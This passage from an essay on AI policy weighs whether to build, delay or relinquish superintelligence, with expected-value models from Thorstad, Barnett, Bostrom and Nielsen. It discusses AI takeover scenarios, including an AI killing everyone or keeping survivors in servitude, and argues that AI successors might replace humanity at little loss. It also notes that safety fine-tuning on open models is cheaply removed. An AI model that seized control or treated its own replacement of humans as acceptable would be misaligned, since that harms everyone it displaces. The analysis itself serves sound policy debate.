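So far the argument has assumed that if humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence, it can expect a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think extinction risk is high are not entitled to assume this. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, supposes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r, gains v, and then faces the same prospects again, so

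W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r and v + W = v/r.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out exactly because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the future that one is trying to save. Even removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one more century of human life. If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries, and taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth a twentieth of a century, or about five years, compared with Bostrom's ten million years.

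The gap arises partly because Bostrom's percentage point is a reduction in the risk that humanity ever fails, whereas most actions reduce risk only for a limited period. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists confusing cumulative risk with risk per period as the first mistake.

Assuming that later centuries are more valuable strengthens the case for safety only somewhat. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 4.5 present centuries, while removing a tenth of a 0.02% risk is worth about five million. Safety is therefore astronomically valuable only if later risk is low, but the people who press for safety usually think risk is high.

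They can escape this result if risk is high now but will soon fall, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. But if the later risk is 1%, the figure is only 1.6, and if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, it is about 0.1, however low the risk falls afterwards. Thorstad compares a short dangerous period to a weekend with a 20% chance of dying each day, followed by a long life. Anyone in that position should spend heavily on safety, but someone who faces a year of such days will almost certainly die, and may do better to enjoy the time left.

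Ord and Sagan hope that the risk will fall as humanity grows wiser, but Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would cut it so far and so fast. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until risk dwindles. Thorstad considers this one of the better arguments, but he objects that it ties danger to consumption, while the dangers that worry pessimists come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them toward it.

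However, Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, leaves out the argument that matters most here, which is that AI itself could end the dangerous period. He sets this possibility aside in a footnote and limits his conclusion to arguments that "do not appeal to AI". Bostrom does appeal to it. He expects a mature civilization to face little further risk because superintelligent advisers could foresee dangers, few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and no disaster on a single planet could kill everyone. These reasons are plausible, but none shows that the risk would fall to the tiny levels Thorstad's model requires.

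Thorstad's objection creates problems for both sides of the relinquishment debate. Suppose the risk without superintelligence stays at 20% per century, and a successful superintelligence would cut it to 0.1% and change nothing else. Success would then be worth an expected 999 centuries and forgoing it only four, so the break-even risk is 99.6%. If superintelligence would change neither the later risk nor the value of a century, the break-even risk is zero and nobody should build it. But pessimists attribute much of the present risk to AI, so a ban that held might itself end the dangerous period and secure the long future that Bostrom wants to protect.

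Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected to its assumption of constant risk. One pointed out that even a 0.01% risk per century makes surviving for ten billion years practically impossible, which seems too gloomy for a civilization spread across many worlds and trying hard to survive. Thorstad answered that the risk would have to keep falling exponentially at a fast enough rate, and that somebody has to explain why it would. Another commenter observed that risk was low for most of human history, so a rise followed by a fall is no stranger than a rise that lasts forever. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who dismisses the time of perils outright, though technology could just as well keep adding new dangers.

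A further objection is that a century could become a billion times more valuable than ours once people use a large part of the Sun's energy. If that happened next century and extinction risk stayed at 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 80 million centuries like ours. So the stakes can be astronomical even if risk never falls. But delay would no longer be a small loss, because each century of waiting would carry a one-in-five chance of extinction.

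### Barnett's objection

Thorstad accepts that extinction would end the value of the future. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett denies this for extinction caused by AI. An asteroid would leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilization and perhaps settle the galaxies. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but would not leave the universe empty. He concludes that we should weigh AI's danger to those people against the lives it could save, and leave out the astronomical numbers.

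Barnett's earlier essay, *The standard case for delaying AI*, adds that people who find replacement by AI uniquely terrible are favoring the human species for its own sake, because every generation dies and is replaced by another, and an impartial utilitarian should not mind whether the successors are human. A commenter replied that human descendants would share far more of our values than an AI would. Barnett answered that AIs' values will not be arbitrary, because human data and training methods will shape them.

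Bostrom's definitions are compatible with Barnett's point. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originates on Earth, whether or not it belongs to our species, so flourishing AI successors would not by themselves be an existential catastrophe. But he also describes a "flawed realization", in which civilization matures but achieves only a small part of the value it could have. One of his examples is a rich civilization of machines that have no consciousness and so cannot enjoy their wealth. Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion, because sophisticated artificial agents could be conscious just as brains are. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Dylan Richardson doubted that their minds would be so much like ours, and suggested that they might have only brief flashes of experience, or suffer, and might never build a civilization.

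Another commenter, Denkenberger, pointed out that the objection holds only if AI successors would be worth almost exactly as much as human ones. Suppose a universe run by AIs that had seized control would be worth 90% as much as one shaped by people. Averting a takeover would then save a tenth of the future's value, and on Bostrom's assumptions, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would still be worth a million years of delay.

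Barnett replies that an AI civilization might be worth more than a human one as easily as less, and that without evidence we should suspend judgment. This is a fair reply to Denkenberger's point, because we cannot tell from the size of the stakes which outcome is better. But people who keep control can still choose to create AI successors if these turn out to be valuable, whereas a human future is no longer possible once an AI has killed everyone. Goals that people choose after reflection also seem more likely to produce something valuable than goals that result by accident from a faulty training process, though nobody can be certain of that.

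Barnett's other answer is that preventing a takeover may only postpone it. If humans eventually lose control anyway, prevention gains them a very short time by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that this argument holds only if the eventual loss is practically certain. If just one in a hundred averted takeovers were averted for good, the million years in the example would fall to ten thousand, still longer than any proposed pause.

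Both answers rest on a broader doubt about whether anyone can foresee what a policy will do over billions of years. Barnett points out that experts cannot agree on the effects of housing policy over thirty years. Extinction is permanent, though, whereas most effects of housing policy fade or get lost among other causes. It is much less clear whether human control would last as long, so Barnett's doubt is more serious for AI takeover than for an asteroid. But it does not apply to every danger from AI. Toby Tremlett noted in the same discussion that people might use AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before any AI can maintain itself. The power stations would then fail, and no successor would remain.

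If Barnett is right about replacement, the cases for delay and for permanent relinquishment both become weaker on the impersonal view. Suppose a world without superintelligence would achieve half the value of a successful one. If failure is worth nothing, the break-even risk is 50%. If failure means an AI civilization worth 40% of success, the break-even risk rises to 83%. If that civilization would be worth at least half as much as success, permanent relinquishment would not be the better choice at any risk of takeover for someone who counts human and AI lives alike.

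## Bostrom's objection that relinquishment is infeasible, and his alternative

Asking whether permanent relinquishment would be better than building superintelligence assumes that humanity could choose relinquishment. Bostrom has long doubted this. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), he wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He proposed instead that people try to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

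### Why a permanent ban might fail

Applied to superintelligence, the objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
2. Companies and governments expect to gain a great deal of money or power by building it.
3. Many of them act independently, and nobody can watch them all closely enough to prevent every attempt.
4. One successful attempt is enough to defeat a ban.
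5. So if research continues, somebody will eventually build superintelligence.

How much cheating a ban can withstand depends on the technology. Bostrom thinks that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single release of destructive nanobots that copy themselves in nature could be fatal. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could overpower everyone, as MIRI believes, a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could be fatal too.

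Small chances of failure then add up. Suppose 20 groups are able to build superintelligence, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so in secret. The ban then has an 18% chance of failing in any one year and an 87% chance of failing within a decade. If only two groups have the ability, the ban has an 18% chance of failing within a decade and an 87% chance of failing within a century. Limiting the number of capable groups can make a ban last much longer, but the ban will still eventually fail if the yearly chance of failure stays constant.

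Bostrom limited his claim to a world with many independent powers, limited surveillance, and technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Today's most advanced AI does not clearly meet the last condition, because it runs on chips that very few companies can make. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute who writes about the dangers of technology, points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that ASML has a near-monopoly on the advanced machines that print circuits onto chips, and that rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. He also doubts that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. Public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them, although no law prohibited them.

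### The technological completion conjecture

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom generalized the claim of inevitability into the technological completion conjecture. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the conjecture describes it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease."

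Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues. A world that stopped all research could avoid superintelligence, but only by accepting the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. If a world bans one line of research and continues the rest, the conjecture implies that the ban will eventually fail. This is plausible, since progress in computing and brain science would keep making the banned research easier. But a stable world government with very good surveillance might suppress one technology indefinitely, and nobody has shown that this is impossible.

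Nielsen (2026) rejects inevitability more directly in *Which Future?*. The number of possible technologies grows explosively as knowledge advances, so he thinks almost all of them "will never be invented", however long people search. That is probably true of particular designs, but Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, and many different designs might provide the same capability. People are also unlikely to overlook superintelligence, since several companies are trying to build it. Nielsen's point would support relinquishment more strongly if only one narrow route led to superintelligence.

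The introductory essay *Differential technological development* notes that Bostrom does not conclude that steering technology is futile. In *Superintelligence*, he observed that scientists often oppose cuts to a field by arguing that somebody else will do the work anyway, but rarely use the same argument to turn down an increase.

### More's and Kurzweil's replies to Joy

Others had made similar objections to Joy within months of his essay. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised medical, material and military advantages. The world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

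More also argued that a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible developers and leave development to hateful or authoritarian ones. Suppose a careful group has a 60% chance of finishing first and a careless group has a 40% chance, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful group finishes first and 30% if the careless group does. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, or 15%. If the careful group withdraws and the careless group continues, the risk doubles to 30%.

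This is a good argument against one group giving up alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that stops both groups. It also assumes that the careful group will stay careful while racing a rival, and that its withdrawal would not slow the rival down. If the careless group depended on copying the careful group, it might take many more years to finish alone, and the extra time might bring its risk below 15%.

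On the ethical side, More accepted that relinquishment would be rational if it drastically reduced the chance of extinction and required little sacrifice, but he denied that it would do either. He argued that billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he described aging and death as a "serial extinction" that people have learned to excuse. He added that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it did improve the odds of survival, because he also valued knowledge and progress. This disagreement about the value of a successful ban would remain even if everyone agreed that a ban could work.

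In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) was more willing to compromise. He shared many of Joy's fears, but thought abandoning a whole field would drive it underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have a monopoly on dangerous expertise. He also thought the fields were too entangled to abandon. Nanotechnology, for example, resulted from a general trend toward smaller devices, which many separate projects were pursuing for different reasons.

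Kurzweil instead favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up only the most dangerous capabilities. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists refrain from building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another design would allow machines to replicate only with codes from a secure central server. Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves, because defenses had developed in response and he put the damage at less than a tenth of a percent of the benefit from computers and networks. But people could improve those defenses after each attack because they survived it. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, but they could do so only if they saw it in time.

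Bostrom's compromise leaves more room for relinquishing superintelligence than it first appears. A ban that covered only superintelligence and allowed narrow medical systems could count as fine-grained, depending on how well developers can separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones. His warning about underground work is also less worrying if secret projects would have far fewer people and computers, because they would probably take longer.

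### Why "later" may be feasible when "never" is not

Bostrom's conjecture concerns what people will eventually achieve and gives no date, so it is consistent with a delay of fifty or five hundred years. A permanent ban has to withstand every attempt to build superintelligence for as long as humanity lasts, but a pause has to last only until it has served its purpose. In the example with two capable groups, the ban has a 67% chance of lasting twenty years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand.

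Even a pause that might fail can be worth trying. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% now and would be 20% after twenty years of safety work. If the pause has a 67% chance of lasting that long, and an early failure leaves the risk at 50%, the average risk is about 30%. To include More's worry about careless developers, suppose instead that an early failure meant the least careful group finished first, with a 90% risk. The average would then be about 43%, still below 50%.

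The infeasibility of never building superintelligence rules out one option, but it does not show that building it now is better than building it later. Anyone who opposes a pause as infeasible has to argue that governments could not maintain one even for the years that safety research needs. Whether they could depends on how well treaties and inspections work, and the completion conjecture has little bearing on that.

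### Changing the order of arrival

If people cannot prevent a technology, they may still be able to affect when it arrives and what exists by then. Bostrom called this "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from others. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* starts with a much older precedent, the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of how to defend cities in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

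The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a protective technology reduces this to 0.1%. The table gives the total risk over the next fifty years.

| Dangerous technology arrives | Protective technology arrives | Years without protection | Total risk over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
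| Year 10 | Year 5 | 0 | 3.9% |
| Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 12.7% |
| Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 20.7% |
| Year 10 | Never | 40 | 55% |
| Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 | 3.0% |

Getting the protection in year 5 instead of year 20 reduces the total risk from about 21% to 4%, even though the dangerous technology arrives on the same date. Even shortening the unprotected period from ten years to five lowers the risk by eight percentage points. Delaying the dangerous technology until year 20 is about as effective as getting the protection earlier, because both eliminate the unprotected period.

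For superintelligence, the protective technology might be a reliable method of control. Most of the danger would then come at launch, so getting the method a year late could be as bad as never getting it.

In 2002, Bostrom thought superintelligence was one of the technologies to speed up. He believed people would have to face its dangers sooner or later. He also believed a superintelligence could help them defend against nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The one possible exception he allowed was that nanotechnology might help scientists copy human minds into computers, which could be a safer route to superintelligence.

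Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 2% risk per year until superintelligence provides a defense. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes ten years earlier, the total is about 35%. But this assumes that the ten years don't make superintelligence safer. If they lowered its risk below about 2%, it would be safer for nanotechnology to come first. If the risk from nanotechnology were only 0.1% per year, lowering the risk from superintelligence to 19% would be enough. Nielsen adds that superintelligence might make nanotechnology more dangerous, by helping people design nanotechnological weapons more than defenses.

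### Newer versions

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later broadened the idea to "differential intellectual progress", which also covers scientific and philosophical work. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, they wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capabilities. Under this version, a better understanding of what goals an AI should have could count as protection even if it led to no new device.

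Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders in a paper they announced in the forum post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology itself less harmful, a defensive technology protects people from its effects, and a substitute provides similar benefits with less danger. For superintelligence, the corresponding examples might be methods of control, stronger computer security, and the narrow systems that Yampolskiy favors. Unlike the others, a good substitute also reduces what people lose by waiting.

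Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants faster progress on technologies, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, that help people protect themselves without concentrating power in a central authority. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls speeding up safety along with capabilities "coceleration". Nielsen defines safety very broadly, including institutions and the physical environment as well as the AI systems themselves.

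In *Which Future?*, Nielsen describes more recent ideas for defending against engineered disease. Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs Red Queen Bio, has suggested wearable devices that detect threats and adjust the wearer's immune system. Another possibility is to make ordinary buildings much harder for pathogens to spread through, as fire codes make them harder to burn. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, so a society can pay for protection on this scale when the danger is common enough. Nielsen admits that nobody has a convincing overall program for superintelligence, though many people are working on parts of the problem.

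### When safety work speeds up the danger

Differential development assumes that people can advance protection without advancing the danger as much. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, doubts that this holds for much alignment work. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it toward the ones they prefer. The method made chatbots much more polite and played a crucial part in the launch of ChatGPT, which helped to start a heavily funded race toward superintelligence. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at leading AI companies have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

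The value of a safety project depends on its net effect on the gap between superintelligence and a reliable way to control it. Suppose developers will have superintelligence in 15 years and reliable control in 20. A project that brings control forward by three years and superintelligence by one reduces the gap from five years to three, while one that brings control forward by one year and superintelligence by two increases it to six. Both would count as safety research, and their sponsors might find it hard to tell them apart. Companies also have more reason to pay for research that makes their products easier to sell.

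AI companies often reply that they have to build more powerful systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this for alignment in the usual sense, but he thinks it leaves out a larger danger. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controlled it and could help people discover cheap ways to cause mass destruction. He notes that developers' safeguards are easy to remove. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to make it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen compares aligning a single AI system to trying to make matches safe, when fire safety depends mostly on how people build and monitor everything else.

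How convincing this is depends on the danger. Vaccines and safer buildings would protect people against a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, but they would do little against a superintelligence that could find another way to attack. If most of the risk comes from losing control of AI, alignment is the protective technology that matters most, and it would be a mistake to neglect it because it also helps companies. Nielsen does not want people to abandon alignment, but he regards control as one part of safety and compares concentrating on it alone to training only your arms for swimming. He suggests judging new work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens defenses and institutions elsewhere in society.

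Some defenses need extra help because markets give companies little reason to provide them. Airlines have strong reasons to prevent crashes, which harm their customers immediately and visibly, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in fifty years. Companies have much less reason to prevent harm that appears decades later or falls on people other than their customers, and Nielsen expects many of the dangers from superintelligence to be like this. A funder who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive could therefore support protections that few customers would pay for, since these are the most neglected and the least likely to make AI products more attractive.

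### Whether anyone can predict the right order

People also have to know which technologies are protective, and this is often hard to judge. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. A country with such a shield may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, but they might also let companies and governments control people's thoughts. Bostrom has warned that some forms of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) are too dangerous, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Nielsen has found that thoughtful people often think the answer in such cases is obvious but disagree about what it is.

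Bostrom kept the principle of differential development but changed his view of what it recommended. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early. By 2014 he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad because it would bring machine intelligence sooner, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book. Cheap computing power might also let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built.

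The same chapter considers whether people should develop brain emulations, detailed computer copies of human brains, before other forms of AI. Emulations might share human values and help people manage the later arrival of superintelligence. But research on them might also help developers build brain-like AI that is neither human nor well understood. And if emulations did come first, humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. Suppose emulations would reduce the later risk from 20% to 10% but carry a 12% risk of their own. The chance of surviving both transitions would be 0.88 × 0.9, or about 79%, slightly worse than the 80% chance without emulations.

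People even disagree about whether superintelligence is more dangerous than what might come before it. *Superintelligence 27* includes an argument from Kenzi Amodei, who starts from the fact that we have seen no sign of a civilization that has spread through space. Something seems to stop civilizations from spreading, and it is probably not an AI that kills its makers and then colonizes the galaxy, because we would expect to see the AI. If the obstacle lies in our future, the dangers that come before superintelligence look worse, which favors faster progress on superintelligence. A commenter replied that an AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet. The obstacle could also be behind us if, for instance, life very rarely begins.

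Supporters of differential development have some answers. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of how technologies depend on one another, which could reveal dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Nielsen recommends repeated assessments by independent groups, and wonders whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help. He also points to easy cases, such as fire-resistant building materials. A funder who chooses correctly somewhat more often than not may still reduce the risk. But a wrong choice about a technology as powerful as superintelligence can do serious harm, so a modest advantage in prediction is much less reassuring for deciding which kind of superintelligence to build first than for choosing building materials.

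### How much cooperation steering needs

Speeding up protection requires much less cooperation than slowing down danger. A single charity can pay for better vaccines or research on controlling superintelligence without anyone else's agreement, and its work is useful even if every other country races ahead. Slowing superintelligence lacks this advantage over a ban, because a developer who slows down alone may lose the lead. The obstacles Bostrom sees to enforcing a ban, such as independent powers and large profits, also make it harder to slow everyone down.

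In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagined that one laboratory had developed advanced nanotechnology, that others would soon follow, and that weapons would be much easier to build than defenses. He thought governments would have to restrict the technology's use temporarily and monitor everyone closely until the defenses were ready, but would not need to ban it. If all attempts to persuade a country to join failed, he thought others should use force or the threat of it. So in the hardest cases his alternative could require enforcement as strict as a ban would, though for a limited time.

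Buterin reached a milder version of the same conclusion. In January 2025, he suggested that if legal liability for AI developers was not enough, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give defenses time to catch up.

Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would make regulations easier to enforce, but Nielsen expects that by default it would increase risk by giving the watchers too much power. He hopes technical limits might help. For example, some forms of encryption let a computer check data without reading it, so a laboratory could screen an order for dangerous DNA without learning the customer's design. Similar methods might let nuclear inspectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. But Nielsen thinks nobody yet knows how to build a whole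 surveillance system that would keep people safe without risking authoritarian rule.

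## The case for building superintelligence to save people now alive

Waiting for protective technologies to catch up takes years, and people die in the meantime. On the impersonal view, their deaths barely affect the comparison because the future at stake is so long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom counts only people who already exist and asks when launching superintelligence would be best for them. His answer is usually within a few years, even at risks of extinction that most people would find appalling.

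### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom objects to Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A person can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but people would still age if they gave up superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live only several more months without an operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient may have a reason to wait if a better surgeon is likely to become available.

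The comparison to a risky operation explains how a high risk can be worth taking, but it exaggerates how desperate most people are. A patient with months to live loses only those months if the operation fails, while the average person alive today would lose about 40 years. A failed operation also leaves everyone else alive. Bostrom counts the death of every existing person, but on the person-affecting view the end of humanity is not a further loss.

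### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of these 20-year-olds die each year, and at that constant rate people would live 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. He considers this cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

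If success would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, the break-even risk is about 97%. If it would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life today, it is 67%. So the 97% figure depends on superintelligence ending aging, and people who doubt that it would should accept far less risk.

The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested that only a few thousand billionaires might get the treatments. If a tenth of survivors got them and the rest lived as they do now, average life expectancy after success would still be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%, but nine people in ten would take that risk without gaining any years.

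These calculations use the risk of death, which may be lower than the risk of losing control of AI. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people might rationally accept an even higher risk of building one. This argument holds only if the survivors' lives would be good. Another commenter thought permanent servitude was a likely result of a near miss, and some forms of servitude would be worse than death.

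Bostrom replied to critics that it would be "highly misleading" to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it doesn't include the option of launching later.

### How long to wait

His next model adds that option and uses two kinds of risk. The transition risk is the one-off probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. The background hazard is each person's yearly risk of dying while superintelligence does not exist.

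Let m₀ be the background hazard, set at 1/40 (2.5%) per year, and let m₁ be the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400. The transition risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year, which is the rate of safety progress. Writing r = −ln(1 − g), the transition risk after t years is

P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt).

A person's expected remaining years of life, if the launch takes place at time t, are then

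E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁.

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. To find the best date, differentiate E(t), set the result to zero and divide by e^(−m₀t), which leaves

1 + r × P/m₁ − m₀ × (1 − P)/m₁ = 0.

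Each term is one effect of waiting slightly longer. The 1 is the extra ordinary life, the middle term is the gain from a safer launch, and the last is the loss from dying before a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for P gives

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This is the launch threshold. Waiting raises life expectancy while the transition risk is above it, and people should launch once the risk has fallen to it.

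If safety progress is 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6%. The best wait is then ln(0.20/0.186)/0.105, or about 0.7 years, for a starting risk of 20%, and about 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%.

A rough calculation can assume that another year of research removes a tenth of the risk and that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during the delay. At a 50% risk, the research removes five percentage points. The delay loses about 1.3 points, which is the 2.5% chance of dying multiplied by the launch's 50% chance of success, so waiting is worthwhile. At a 15% risk, the research removes only 1.5 points, while the delay loses about 2.1 because the launch is 85% likely to succeed, so waiting is not worthwhile.

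If progress is only 1% a year, the threshold rises to 69%. People should then launch immediately if the risk is 50%, but wait about 14 years if it is 80%.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Launch threshold | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
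| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits occur when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but still useful, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. A disturbing consequence is that if safety research is nearly hopeless, under the model it is better to launch at once unless the risk is extremely high, because people now alive would otherwise die while waiting for safety improvements that were unlikely to come.

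The exact launch date also matters less than the precise figures suggest. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. But any wait of up to about 28 years still beats launching now. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is eight months, which adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years.

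### Too many early deaths

The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A background death rate of 2.5% a year, applied to eight billion people, means about 550,000 deaths a day. The actual number, which Bostrom cites, is 170,000. The model's figure is too high because it gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, while real deaths are concentrated in old age. Both patterns can produce an average of 40 remaining years of life, but the model's pattern has many more deaths in the first decade.

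This matters because the launch threshold depends on the death rate at the time of the decision. The actual rate is about 0.8% a year. With that rate and 10% safety progress, the formula gives a threshold of about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait lengthens to about 20 years. This estimate is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best wait would still be much longer than nine years. The go/no-go result of 97% does not change, because it uses only the two life expectancies.

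### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

So far, a year of life a thousand years from now has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, so Bostrom adds a yearly discount rate, ρ, which changes the threshold to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). At a rate of 3%, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 is worth only about 33. Success is then worth 1.8 times as much as forgoing superintelligence, down from 35 times, and the break-even risk for building it now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%.

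Superintelligence might also make life better, which is a reason to hurry, but Bostrom shows that this reason has a limit. With 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, the threshold cannot exceed about 34% even if life after success is infinitely good. That life is available after an early launch or a late one, so the best date is the one that gives people the best chance of reaching it. Similarly, in the original model with a 50% risk at the start, raising the 1,400 years to a billion would shorten the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, while reducing the 1,400 to 60 would lengthen it to almost 20.

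A higher discount rate can shorten or lengthen the best wait, depending on how much better life would be after success. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10%, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life after success is twice as good, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If life is only longer, the same change lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5.

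Finally, extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom gives x years a value proportional to x^(1−γ), where γ (gamma) is the risk-aversion coefficient. He uses 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value length of life. Without discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40. Someone with this coefficient would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, but would accept the gamble if the risk of death were 35%. Many people would surely refuse that too, so 0.26 may be too low for a choice like this.

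The table adds these changes one at a time, using Bostrom's results.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | none | 14 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| And life after success twice as good | none | 6.7 years | none | 27 years |
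| And risk aversion of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes do not overturn the basic result. This is fair when safety progress is 10% a year or more. At 1% a year, the best wait from a 50% risk ranges from nothing to 29 years, so the answer depends heavily on how people value their later years. Even the best wait can still leave a large risk. With all three changes and 10% progress a year, people who start from a 50% risk should launch when the chance of killing everyone is about 21%. If they start from 80% with 1% progress, they should launch at 58%.

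### Priority to the worst off

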